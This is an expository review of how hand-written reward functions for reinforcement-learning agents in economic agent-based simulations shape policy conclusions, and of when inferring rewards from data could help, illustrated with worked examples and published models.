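# Hand-designed reward functions in simulations with learning agents: how conclusions depend on the reward, and when inferring the reward helps

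## Simulations whose agents learn from a reward

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which aggregate outcomes, such as unemployment or the spread of a disease, arise from many individually modelled agents, such as people, households, firms or banks. The modeller specifies what each agent can observe, what it can do and how it interacts with the others, then runs the simulation and records the aggregate outcomes. In a growing number of these models, the agents learn by trial and error to maximise the total of a numerical score, called a reward, instead of following prewritten rules of behaviour. The modeller usually writes the formula for the reward by hand.

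Such models inform real decisions. Borsos, Carro and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-based modeling at central banks*, found that central banks and similar institutions first applied them to payment systems and, after the financial crisis of 2007–09, mostly to financial stability. The models are attractive because their agents can differ and interact, so a model can produce booms and busts and show which groups a policy helps or hurts. Outside economics, *Modeling Agent Behaviors for Policy Analysis Via Reinforcement Learning* (2021) put learning agents into a simulation of influenza transmission. It starts from the premise, which applies to the whole field, that inferences from an agent-based model are only as valid as the model's account of how agents behave.

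### A small economy with fixed rules

A simulated economy might contain households, firms, a bank and a government. In each period, households work for wages, deposit some of the money and spend the rest. Firms set prices, hire workers, borrow from the bank and produce goods. The government taxes incomes and pays the revenue back to households. If the bank cuts its lending, some firms hire fewer people, households spend less, other firms sell less, and more loans go bad. The result is a recession, even though the program contains no rule for one.

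*Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling* (Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues, 2024) uses an established model that has all of these parts except the government. The model has 1,000 workers, 100 firms making consumption goods, 20 firms making machinery, and one bank. Each consumer visits a few randomly chosen firms and buys from the cheapest first. Unsold goods perish at the end of the period.

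In the original model, a consumption-goods firm sets its price and output by a fixed rule based on whether it sold everything it made and how its price compares with the market average.

| | Price below average | Price at or above average |
|---|---|---|
| **Sold everything** | Raise the price | Raise output |
| **Goods left over** | Cut output | Cut the price |

Price changes are random percentages up to a set maximum, and output changes are a set fraction of the shortage or surplus. The rule is easy to read and takes little compute, but it is an economist's guess about how firms behave. Brusatin and colleagues call rules of this kind cumbersome to design and difficult to justify. *EconAI* (2026) adds that experts have to recalibrate hand-written rules for every new setting.

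Brusatin and colleagues then replaced between one and twenty of the hundred firms with learners. A learning firm observes the same two quantities as a rule-following firm and also adjusts its price and output, but it has no preset rule for when to adjust each. Its reward in each period is its inflation-adjusted profit, or a penalty of −100 if it goes bankrupt. During training, the learners found three distinct strategies for making money. Which one was most profitable depended on how many firms each consumer compared and how many other firms were learning. Total output rose as learners replaced rule-followers, though in some cases the economy became less stable. The modellers wrote the reward instead of the strategies, and they describe this as easier than writing the rules.

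### How an agent learns from a reward

The Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of such an agent's situation. For example, a household might decide each month how much to spend. Its *state* $s$ is everything that bears on the decision, such as savings, wage and prices. Its *action* $a$ is the amount it spends. The *dynamics* $p(s'|s,a)$ are the probabilities of moving from the present state to each possible next state $s'$ after that action, and they reflect interest payments, taxes and the risk of losing a job. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ is the number the household receives that month, which economists call utility or payoff. The *discount factor* $\beta$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At 0.95, the value Brusatin and colleagues used, a reward twenty periods away counts for about 36 per cent of the same reward today. "Markov" refers to the assumption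 that the present state contains everything from the past that matters for the future.

A *decision rule* $\pi$ maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. The agent's problem is to find the rule with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards:

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right]$$

$V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$ for an agent that acts as well as possible from then on. Searching over all decision rules for an endless future looks hopeless, but the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, reduces the problem to one step at a time:

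$$V(s)=\max_{a}\left[\,r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\right]$$

The value of a state equals the reward for the best action now plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Suppose that spending freely brings a reward of 10 this month and leaves the household in a state worth 40, while saving brings 6 and leads to a state worth 50. With $\beta=0.95$, spending is worth $10+38=48$ and saving is worth $6+47.5=53.5$, so the household saves. $V$ appears on both sides of the equation, but *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that a discount factor below 1 guarantees a single solution. A computer can start from any guess at $V$, calculate the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess, and repeat until the values barely change.

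That procedure requires the dynamics in explicit form and a pass through every state. A household with ten relevant variables, each on a grid of a hundred values, has $100^{10}$ states. Reinforcement learning avoids both requirements by learning from experience. In Q-learning, the method of Brusatin and colleagues, the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of what each action is worth in each state, and corrects it after every step:

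$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\,r+\beta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

The term in brackets, the surprise, is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, minus the agent's previous estimate. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each surprise moves the estimate. If the household valued saving at 50, then received a reward of 6 and reached a state it values at 60 (57 after discounting), the surprise is $6+57-50=13$, and with $\alpha=0.1$ the estimate rises to 51.3. The agent must also take some actions that look inferior, because otherwise it could not discover that it had underestimated them. Larger simulations replace the table of estimates with neural networks but use the reward in the same way.

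For one agent in a stable environment, Q-learning provably reaches the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. This guarantee does not extend to an economy with many learners, because each firm's best price depends on the prices of other firms, which are changing too. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that in most of the macroeconomic work "convergence" means only that further training stopped changing behaviour, which does not prove that the agents have reached an equilibrium.

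Rawat also distinguishes two uses of these methods, which can share the same code. Some researchers use reinforcement learning as a solver, to compute what ideally rational agents would do when the Bellman equation is too large to solve directly. Others use it to describe how people come to behave, including their mistakes. The learning firms in the model above fit the first use better, because each trains for a hundred runs of 5,000 periods, more experience than any actual firm has. In both uses, the reward defines the agent's goal, and the learning algorithm does not change it.

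The word "policy" regularly causes confusion between the two fields because economists use it for something a government does, such as a tax rate or a regulation, while machine learning researchers use it for an agent's mapping from states to actions. A paper on simulated taxation may therefore report that a new policy changed the households' policies. Using "policy" only for governments and "decision rule" for agents removes the ambiguity. The distinction matters most where the government is itself a learning agent with a decision rule for choosing policies. Its reward is then a measure of social welfare, called the planner's objective.

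### The Lucas critique

Governments usually use simulations to predict what would happen under rules not yet in force. The economist Robert Lucas gave the classic reason to distrust such predictions in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). The large forecasting models of his day consisted of equations fitted to past data, such as consumption as a function of income or investment as a function of taxes. To evaluate a policy, economists changed the policy variables and left the fitted coefficients alone. But the coefficients summarise the decisions of people who were doing the best they could under the rules, prices and constraints they faced at the time. Under different ones they would decide differently, so, as Lucas wrote, "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models."

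His consumption example shows the mechanism. Households spend a fixed share of their permanent income, the steady income that is worth as much as the earnings they expect. Income changes for both lasting and temporary reasons, and a household cannot immediately tell which is which, so its best forecast is a weighted average of past incomes, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ for each period back. An economist who regresses consumption on past incomes will find a good and stable fit. If the government then announces a permanent supplement to everyone's income, permanent income rises by the whole supplement, and households that understand the announcement immediately raise their spending by the same fixed share of it. The fitted equation treats the first payment like any other rise in income, as probably temporary, so it predicts only $1-\beta\lambda$ of the true first-period response.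 With $\beta=0.95$ and, for illustration, $\lambda=0.6$, that is 43 per cent. The forecast eventually catches up if the supplement is constant, but not if it keeps growing.

The errors can be large. Economists' standard method for estimating the effect of a tax credit for business investment assumed that firms expected every tax change to last. But a firm that expects the credit to end next year has a strong reason to buy its machines now. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as the standard method implied.

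The third example mattered most at the time. Suppliers notice the price of their own product before they learn what has happened to prices in general, so they mistake part of any general inflation for higher demand for their product and produce more. Data from a period of steady average inflation will then reliably show higher output when inflation is higher. But if a government permanently raises inflation to exploit this relationship, suppliers come to expect the higher inflation and the extra output disappears.

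Lucas did not dispute that the fitted models forecast well over a few quarters. He thought economists could still evaluate policies, so long as governments follow rules that people know and understand. In the consumption example, economists can still work out the response to the supplement, because the household's aim stays the same while its weights on past income change. A prediction across regimes has to rest on something that does not change with the regime, and the obvious candidate is what people want.

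Fixed rules in an agent-based model are open to the same objection as fitted coefficients. If the government in the small economy began to tax unsold goods, real firms would presumably be more cautious about how much they produce. Firms following the rule in the table would carry on as before, because the rule doesn't take the tax into account. Learning firms retrained under the tax would settle on a different rule, because the tax would lower their profits whenever they overproduced.

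This prospect drew modellers to learning agents. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) built a simulated economy in which workers learn how to earn a living while a government learns how to tax them. They objected to the "ad hoc" and rigid rules of earlier agent-based models and wrote that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because its agents adapt together with the policy. Whether adaptation alone is enough to avoid the critique is disputed. Still, the approach has spread. *ABIDES-Economist* (2024) offers a simulator in which every household and firm, the central bank and the government can learn, and *Economic World Model* (2026) lists applications to saving, pricing, taxation and the design of institutions. Rawat describes a model by Mi and colleagues with a government, a financial intermediary, firms and up to ten thousand households.

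### What the modeller still has to assume

When agents learn how to behave, the modeller no longer has to invent a behavioural rule but still has to invent the reward. A tax change alters the dynamics of the Markov decision process or the income on which the reward depends. The agents then learn a new decision rule using the same reward formula as before. If that formula misstates what households care about, for instance by giving leisure too little weight against income, the agents will adapt fully to the new tax, but not as real households would.

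In *Enhancing Agent-Based Models with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Macroeconomic Crisis Analysis*, a January 2026 summary of a project at the University of Oxford, Lickel writes that hand-designed rewards are "hard to justify, compare, or transfer across regimes", and that a simulation's conclusions are therefore sensitive to them. A modeller seldom has evidence for one set of weights over another. Two teams that chose different rewards have no common scale for judging whose households are more realistic. A reward that produces plausible behaviour in ordinary times may also produce implausible behaviour in a crisis, when governments most want advice. Lickel also makes the ethical point that a formula for what households prioritise is a value judgement, which simulations of crisis policy rarely make explicit.

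Lickel proposes to infer the household reward from survey data on real households and then hold it fixed while policies and shocks vary. Econometricians have long worked in a similar way. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has been so high for so long that past data contain almost no information on the effects of a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues used Danish drivers' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then computed how they would buy and trade cars under other tax rates. By their calculation, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on fuel would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. This is a counterfactual prediction about a tax regime nobody has observed, and it is reliable only if the inferred preferences would stay the same after the reform.

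Lickel's summary describes the sensitivity of conclusions to the reward as an open challenge but does not measure it. How much do a simulation's results change when the modeller writes a different but equally defensible reward? After the regime changes, does a reward inferred from observed behaviour predict what people do better than one written by hand?

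## How a modeller writes a reward and on what grounds

A reward usually fits on one line, but writing it involves at least seven decisions. The modeller chooses which outcomes count, how quickly extra amounts of a good outcome lose value, how much weight each outcome gets, how much the future matters, how strongly to encourage random exploration, whether to add penalties or other aids to learning, and what units to use. Modellers explain some of these decisions carefully and others not at all.

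### What the agent cares about

In the economy of Zheng and colleagues, workers move around a map, gather stone and wood, trade them and build houses for coins. At any step, a worker's utility is

$$u=\frac{C^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}-L$$

Here $C$ is the number of coins the worker holds after tax, $L$ is the total labour the worker has done so far, and $\eta$ sets how quickly additional coins lose value. The reward at each step is the change in this utility since the previous step. Over a run, these changes add up to final utility minus starting utility, so, discounting aside, a worker tries to finish with many coins and little accumulated labour. Economists normally use $C$ for consumption, but these workers never consume anything and value the coins themselves.

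Households in *ABIDES-Economist* do consume. Their reward in each quarter is a sum over the firms $j$:

$$\sum_j\left[\frac{c_j^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}-\nu n_j^2+\mu\,\mathrm{sign}(m)\frac{|m|^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

Here $c_j$ is what the household buys from firm $j$, $n_j$ is the hours it works there, and $m$ is its savings, which are negative if it is in debt. The weights $\nu$ and $\mu$ set the importance of labour and savings relative to consumption. The reward sums over firms, and the labour penalty rises with the square of the hours at each firm, so working 480 hours at each of two firms carries half the penalty of working 960 hours at one. The sum also counts savings once per firm, although they do not depend on the firm, so adding a third firm to a two-firm economy would raise their weight by half.

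Firms have simpler aims. A learning firm in the model of Brusatin and colleagues receives

$$r_{i,t}=\begin{cases}\text{profit}_{i,t}&\text{if } A_{i,t}>0\\-100&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $A$ is the firm's assets. Profit is revenue minus the costs of labour, investment, debt instalments and dividends. Shareholders would count dividends as a benefit, but this formula counts them as a cost. In *ABIDES-Economist* a firm's reward is its revenue minus its wage bill, minus a charge $\chi pY$ for the risk of holding unsold stock $Y$ at price $p$.

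In these three models, the rewards of households and firms don't depend on how others fare, so envy, generosity and a sense of fairness play no part in their decisions. Only the public authorities have rewards that depend on everyone's outcomes.

### How fast value falls off

Both household rewards use the same family of curves, which economists call isoelastic utility or constant relative risk aversion. One more unit is worth $C^{-\eta}$ to someone who already has $C$ units, so each doubling of $C$ cuts the value of a further unit by the same percentage. When the exponent $\eta$ is 1, the curve is the logarithm. *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the logarithm for learning households in a real business cycle model, a standard theory of economic fluctuations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Monetary Model* (Chen, Joseph and colleagues, 2023) trains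 a single household in a small model of monetary and fiscal policy and sets $\eta$ to 3.

| Model | Exponent | Fall in the value of one more unit when the amount doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 0.23 | 15% |
| *ABIDES-Economist* | 0.33 | 20% |
| *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | 1 | 50% |
| Chen and colleagues | 3 | 88% |

In the economy of Zheng and colleagues, building a house takes 2.1 units of labour and earns the least skilled builder 10 coins. Leaving taxes and materials aside, with an exponent of 0.23 that builder gains from building another house until it holds about 880 coins. If the exponent were 0.5, it would stop gaining at about 20 coins.

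### Weights and units

The effect of a weight in a reward depends on the units of the quantity it multiplies. In *ABIDES-Economist* the weight on labour is 0.5 and a household works 480 hours a quarter by default. Without rescaling, the penalty for that work would be $0.5\times480^2=115{,}200$, while the most a household can request from a firm, 24 units of goods, gives a utility of about 12.5. The modellers therefore normalise the reward before training by dividing hours by 480, which reduces the penalty for a normal quarter's work to 0.5.

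Dividing a whole reward by one positive number doesn't change which decision rule is best. But *ABIDES-Economist* divides a firm's revenue by the default price times default consumption, and its wage bill by the default wage times default hours. If the default is the middle value of each range, these divisors are $322\times12=3{,}864$ and $32.06\times480\approx15{,}389$ per household. A dollar of revenue then counts about four times as much as a dollar of wages, so a firm that spent an extra $1,000 on wages to sell an extra $500 of goods would lose money but gain reward. The stated purpose of the normalisation is to ease learning, but it also changes the firm's objective.

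The central bank's reward in the same model has a similar problem:

$$-(\text{inflation}-1.02)^2+0.25\,(\text{output})^2$$

Inflation is the ratio of this year's prices to last year's, and output is a fraction of its default level. Inflation ten percentage points above target therefore lowers the reward by only $0.1^2=0.01$, and when output is near its default, a 2 per cent rise in production makes up for it. The reward gives inflation less priority than the 0.25 suggests.

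### Patience, exploration and help with learning

The discount factor can describe how patient people are, or it can be a setting that makes an algorithm work. Chen and colleagues use it to describe patience, and choose 0.99 per quarter because it implies a real interest rate of about 4 per cent a year. Zheng and colleagues list their value, 0.998 per step, among the settings of the learning algorithm. With 100 steps to a tax year, their workers value a reward one year away at 82 per cent of the same reward today, against 96 per cent for the household of Chen and colleagues. The workers are therefore much less patient, although Zheng and colleagues do not present this as a claim about workers.

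A modeller can make agents explore without changing the reward. In Brusatin and colleagues' model, firms begin by acting entirely at random. The chance of a random action falls with each training run until it reaches 1 per cent, and trained firms no longer act at random. Zheng and colleagues instead add an entropy term to the training objective that favours unpredictable behaviour, with a weight of 0.025 for workers and 0.125 for the government. The term keeps agents from settling too early on one way of behaving, but it also makes them maximise a mixture of utility and randomness.

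Other additions help agents early in training. Most actions in the house-building economy require labour, which lowers utility, and few earn income, so an untrained worker loses utility by doing almost anything and may learn to do nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore phase in the utility penalty for labour during training, and later the taxes. The final reward is the one in the equation, but if the economy has several stable patterns of behaviour, this gradual introduction could affect which one the workers adopt.

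The −100 for bankruptcy in Brusatin and colleagues' reward makes failure worse than an ordinary loss, but its weight depends on how much the firm usually earns. At their discount factor of 0.95, a steady profit of 5 per period is worth 100 in total, so for a firm that normally earns 5, the penalty doubles the loss of future profits that bankruptcy already causes. For a firm that earns 500, the penalty adds only 1% to that loss. Brusatin and colleagues do not explain why they chose 100.

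### Where the numbers come from

| | Estimated from individual behaviour | Borrowed from other work | Conventional | Set or tuned by the modellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Nothing | Shape of the reward, from the theory of optimal taxation | Isoelastic curve | Exponent, labour costs, discount factor, entropy weights |
| *ABIDES-Economist* | Nothing | Household exponent, weights and discount factor; central bank's target and weight | Profit as the core of the firm's aim | Charge for unsold stock, firm's discount factor, normalisation, welfare weights |
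| Brusatin and colleagues | Nothing | Nothing | Profit as the firm's aim | Bankruptcy penalty, discount factor |

A number can change its meaning when one paper borrows it from another. *ABIDES-Economist* credits all four household values to the 2021 version of the paper by Chen and colleagues. The discount factor and the weight on labour match those in the January 2023 version, but the exponent there is 3, while *ABIDES-Economist* has 0.33, roughly the inverse. Chen and colleagues describe their exponent as the inverse of an elasticity, so somebody may have inverted it, or the 2021 version may have used another value. The two exponents describe very different households, as the table of exponents shows.

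Chen and colleagues took the weight of 0.1 on savings from a 2005 paper by Evans and Honkapohja and applied it to money balances, which their household holds alongside government bonds. *ABIDES-Economist* borrows the weight but applies it to all savings and debts. Its experiments use 1.0 instead, as do those in its companion paper, *Empirical Equilibria in Agent-based Economic systems with Learning agents* (Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and Balch, 2024). Neither paper explains the increase.

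Economic theory supports the general shape of these rewards, in which people prefer more to less, value further units less than the first ones, and dislike working. The theory doesn't specify the numbers, and often doesn't specify the formula either. For example, Zheng and colleagues use a second household reward in the same paper, for a simpler economy in which each worker makes a single decision, how many hours to work. This reward is income after tax minus $0.0005\,l^{3.5}$, where $l$ is hours of labour, so an extra dollar is worth as much to the rich as to the poor. They used that economy to check whether their simulated government could find the tax rates that an established formula recommends.

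Modellers also choose a reward because it is conventional. *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* justifies the logarithm in its reward as "very commonly used". The simulator *JaxMARL-BC* (2026) also bases households' reward on consumption and labour, as textbook models do. With a single household it reduces to the standard business cycle model, and with many identical households it reproduces a well-known model by Krusell and Smith. Researchers can therefore compare what the agents learn with known solutions. This comparison is a good test of the learning algorithm, but it is not evidence that real households value consumption logarithmically.

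Modellers rely less on direct evidence about people. Chen and colleagues note that their exponent of 3 lies between 1 and 3.5, the range in earlier research. *ABIDES-Economist* uses US statistics for hourly wages (from the legal minimum of $7.25 up to $56.87), working hours, tax brackets and the price of bread. These figures determine what agents can do, but the model uses no comparable data to set their preferences. Lickel proposes inferring the household reward from survey data, which would fill this gap.

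Rawat contrasts how economists and engineers study decisions over time. Economists put most of their effort into estimating what people want and how their environment works, and the best decision rule follows from those estimates. Engineers usually take the objective as given and work on computing the best decision rule. This makes sense for a robot, because its designer decides what it is for. Modellers who use engineers' methods to simulate households can easily take the objective as given too, even though no designer chose what households want.

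### Why a good fit is weak support

A modeller without direct evidence can still check whether the simulated economy resembles the real one. Zheng and colleagues "roughly calibrated" their workers' skills and labour costs so that the incomes of trained workers would resemble the 2018 US distribution. *ABIDES-Economist* and Dwarakanath and colleagues checked that the firm with higher prices sells less and that higher inflation pushes interest rates up. The first check is easy to pass, because it requires little more than households that like goods and have limited money. The second is only slightly harder to pass when the central bank's reward penalises missing an inflation target.

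More demanding comparisons run into a deeper difficulty, which is that different rewards can produce the same aggregates. Suppose a household has no savings, spends its whole wage and has the reward from *ABIDES-Economist* without the savings term, $c^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)-0.5n^2$. If the wage is $w$, consumption is $c=wn$, and the hours that maximise the reward are

$$n=w^{(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)}$$

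At a wage of 1, the household works 1 unit of time and produces 1 unit of output whatever the value of the exponent $\gamma$, so every value fits the data on hours, output and consumption perfectly. Suppose the government then takes 20 per cent of wages and spends it on something that does not affect the household.

| Exponent | Hours before the tax | Hours after the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
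| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.12 |

With the lowest exponent, the household works less because work pays less, while with the highest it works more because it badly needs the lost income. A modeller can therefore predict that the tax will lower output, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on which of three rewards they use, even though all three fitted the past equally well.

Different rewards could also produce the income distribution that Zheng and colleagues report. Their reward penalises labour equally for all workers, so differences in income come from skill and access to resources. A similar distribution could arise among equally skilled workers if some disliked work less than others. The case for redistribution would be quite different in that economy, because the poorer workers would have chosen to work less.

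A model can fit the data well without giving households a reward to maximise. *Economic World Model* instead copies household behaviour from survey data (behavioural cloning). Its simulated distribution of household consumption overlaps with the observed one by 94.9 per cent, and its one-year forecasts for 2024 came within 0.8 per cent of actual output, consumption and productive capital. A close fit is therefore weak evidence of what real households maximise.

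Fit does rule out some rewards, such as a formula under which nobody works. Including people's responses to different wages or taxes in the comparison would rule out many more. In the example above, one observation at a second wage would distinguish the three exponents.

### What people pursue and what is good for them

A household's reward can represent what people pursue or what is good for them. The test of the first, descriptive kind is whether it predicts people's behaviour. A government can use the second, normative kind to judge policies. The two often differ, since people smoke, save too little for old age and work until they become ill.

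Simulations tend to use the same formula to generate agents' behaviour and to measure their welfare. The government in *ABIDES-Economist* maximises a weighted sum of the households' own rewards, so the exponent and the weight on savings, which the modellers chose to generate behaviour, also define welfare. A positive weight on savings may be a convenient way to make simulated households save, but a government that maximises the sum of these rewards will treat unspent money as a benefit in itself.

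Zheng and colleagues tried two versions of the planner's objective. The first is also a weighted sum of utilities, with each worker's weight inversely proportional to income. The second ignores the workers' utilities and multiplies equality by productivity:

$$\left(1-\frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{gini}\right)\times\sum_{i=1}^{N}C_i$$

The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 when all $N$ workers hold the same number of coins. For two workers, the formula equals twice the coins of the poorer one, although it looks like a balance between two goals. A government with this objective is therefore indifferent between the two holding 100 and 300 coins and both holding 100. The formula also leaves out labour. If both workers exhausted themselves to earn one more coin each, the government's objective would rise, although both could be worse off by their own rewards.

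Better data on behaviour would not settle which objective is right, because behaviour does not show how much one household's gain should count against another's loss. If a modeller doubles every number in one household's reward, the household behaves exactly as before, but a government that adds up rewards now gives that household twice the weight. Dwarakanath and colleagues face a version of this problem when they total the gains that households, firms and authorities could make by switching strategies. They warn that the total may not be meaningful because the units of utility differ between types of agent, and they also report percentages.

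*ABIDES-Economist* at least makes explicit its judgement about which households deserve more help. Its government gives a weight of 0.7 to a household with savings of 0.5, on the formula's scale, and a weight of 2.2 to one with debts of 0.5. Someone who thinks debtors deserve less help can change these weights without altering any household's reward.

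## How simulated outcomes change when the reward changes

A government can use a simulation to choose between two policies, but the result may depend on a number in the agents' reward that nobody has evidence for. For example, the government can help a household that struggles with debt in a recession by sending it money (a transfer) or by letting it postpone part of what it owes (a moratorium).

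### A transfer or a moratorium

Suppose the household earns 10 and owes 4. Its reward is the logarithm of what it spends, minus a penalty $\kappa$ if it defaults. The penalty stands for shame, legal trouble and a damaged credit record. Repaying leaves 6 to spend and defaulting leaves 10, so the household repays only if

$$\ln 6>\ln 10-\kappa,\quad\text{that is,}\quad\kappa>\ln(10/6)=0.511$$

A transfer of 2 raises income to 12. A moratorium halves the payment to 2. A household that repays has 8 left to spend under either policy, but only the transfer helps a household that defaults.

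| | Spending if it repays | Spending if it defaults | Repays if $\kappa$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No policy** | 6 | 10 | ln(10/6) = 0.511 |
| **Transfer** | 8 | 12 | ln(12/8) = 0.405 |
| **Moratorium** | 8 | 10 | ln(10/8) = 0.223 |

Now let the government score each policy as the household's spending minus 5 if it defaults.

| Penalty $\kappa$ | No policy | Transfer | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
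| **0.2** | 5 (defaults) | 7 (defaults) | 5 (defaults) |
| **0.3** | 5 (defaults) | 7 (defaults) | 8 (repays) |
| **0.45** | 5 (defaults) | 8 (repays) | 8 (repays) |

The transfer wins 7 to 5 if the penalty is 0.2, and the moratorium wins 8 to 7 if it is 0.3. Without a policy, all three households default, so a modeller who had observed them only in this recession could not tell them apart.

The reversal also depends on how much the government subtracts for a default. If it subtracted 3 instead of 5, the transfer would rank higher at penalties of both 0.2 and 0.3. In a mixed population the change is gradual, but the ranking still reverses. If some households have a penalty of 0.2 and the rest 0.3, the moratorium ranks higher once those at 0.3 exceed two thirds of the population.

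*Enhancing macroeconomic Agent-Based Models (ABMs) with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lickel, slides, January 2026) claims that policy rankings can change under equally plausible rewards, and names moratoria and transfers as a case where the choice of reward affects who benefits. The slides report no experiment. The arithmetic above shows that such a reversal is possible, but not how often one would occur in a model with thousands of interacting households.

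### Why small changes can have large effects

The household either repays or defaults, so most changes in the penalty have no effect and a few have a large one. A modeller who starts from 0.3 under the moratorium and tries values 20 per cent higher and lower would see no change, because the threshold lies just outside that range, and might wrongly conclude that the penalty is unimportant.

Choices about cooperation also have thresholds. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, analyse a game in which each player has a dollar and can put any part of it into a common fund. The fund multiplies the contributions, at a lower rate beyond a certain amount, and divides the result equally. Suppose there are five players, and the fund triples the first part of each contribution and doubles the rest. Contributors get back 60 cents per dollar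 on the first part and 40 cents per dollar on the rest, so a selfish player gives nothing. If each player instead keeps a share $s$ of its payoff and divides the remainder equally among the other four, contributing the first part leaves a player better off when $s$ is below 3/5, and contributing the rest does so when $s$ is below 2/5. As $s$ falls, contributions jump at these two values and otherwise stay constant.

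Interaction between agents can amplify the effect of a change in the reward. If every ten defaults make banks tighten credit enough to cause five more, ten initial defaults eventually lead to a total of 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20. Slightly lowering the default penalty in the reward would then have twice the effect that a modeller would expect from studying one household.

In the house-building economy of Zheng and colleagues, a change that affects one worker directly can affect the others through trade. When the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rose, the most skilled worker, who earned that much, bought less stone and wood, so prices and trading volume fell. The two least skilled workers became poorer, although they never earned enough to pay the higher rate. Such interactions also distorted a standard estimate of the elasticity of income, which measures how strongly incomes respond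 to tax rates. A regression of taxes on incomes put the elasticity at about 0.87, but an established tax formula worked best in this economy with a value of about 3. These results concern taxes, but a reward that made the most skilled worker less eager for coins would presumably also affect the others through trade.

Changing the reward can also change which outcomes are stable. Suppose default is less shameful when it is common, so that the penalty $\kappa$ is 0.6 if nobody defaults and 0.2 if everybody does. Under the moratorium, a household prefers to repay if the others repay and to default if the others default. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and the government's score is 8 in one and 5 in the other. If the penalty were 0.05 higher at every default rate, universal default would no longer be stable under the moratorium, because the penalty would then be 0.25, above the threshold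 of 0.223. It would still be stable under the transfer, whose threshold is 0.405.

A government that learns adapts its policy to whatever the simulated households do. In the first example, it would choose the transfer at a penalty of 0.2 and the moratorium at 0.3, and it would look successful in both simulations. A wrong reward does harm only when the policy is used outside the simulation. If the modeller assumes 0.3 but the true value is 0.2, the government introduces the moratorium and scores 5, when the transfer would have scored 7.

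### Experiments that change the planner's objective

Zheng and colleagues compared several tax systems in six versions of their economy, with four or ten workers and different maps. One was a stylised version of the US federal income tax, whose rates rise with income. Another used a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and their elasticity. A third was the schedule the simulated government learned. For each combination of tax system and economy, they ran the training ten times on the open map and five times on the maps divided by water.

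With welfare measured as a weighted sum of the workers' utilities, the Saez tax beat the US schedule in every version. With welfare measured as equality multiplied by productivity, the US schedule often came out ahead, especially with ten workers, even though the elasticity in the Saez formula was chosen separately for each objective to give the best result. The workers' reward formula was the same throughout, so the reversal is good evidence that rankings depend on the planner's objective, but it doesn't show whether they also depend on the workers' reward.

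The learned tax schedule also sometimes depended on the objective. With four workers on the open map, the government learned similar schedules for both objectives. With ten, the schedules differed, and rates were lower overall when the government maximised equality times productivity. On the open map, the learned taxes outperformed the Saez tax on the utility measure by over 8 per cent with four workers and over 2 per cent with ten. On equality times productivity, the margins were over 12 and 8.6 per cent, respectively.

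Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found a similar dependence on the reward in a simulated economy of 100 households, where a learning government could add a basic income to its taxes. The option of a basic income reduced inequality when the government's objective was low inequality or a mixture of low inequality and output per person, but it had no clear effect on inequality when the objective was output per person alone. A claim that basic income reduces inequality in this model is therefore incomplete without the government's objective, because the government sets the payment and the taxes that finance it.

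### Experiments that change the agents' own reward

The clearest experiments on agents' rewards use social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone loses if all do so. Two of these games appear in several versions. In Clean Up, players earn a point for each apple they collect, but apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them remain, and a patch never recovers once players have picked all its apples.

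Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, added envy and guilt to the reward in groups of five:

$$u_i=r_i-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,0)-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,0)$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's own reward and $N$ is the number of players. The weight $\alpha$ sets the penalty for having less than others (envy), and $\beta$ sets the penalty for having more (guilt). Because players collect apples at different times, the comparisons use running totals that give older rewards progressively less weight.

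In Clean Up, guilt helped but envy did not. In groups of five guilty agents, two came to clean the river regularly. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, while a single envious agent was enough to protect the apples, because it used the game's fines to punish agents that took too many. However, the fines consumed much of what the group gained. A modeller who tested these rewards in only one game would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

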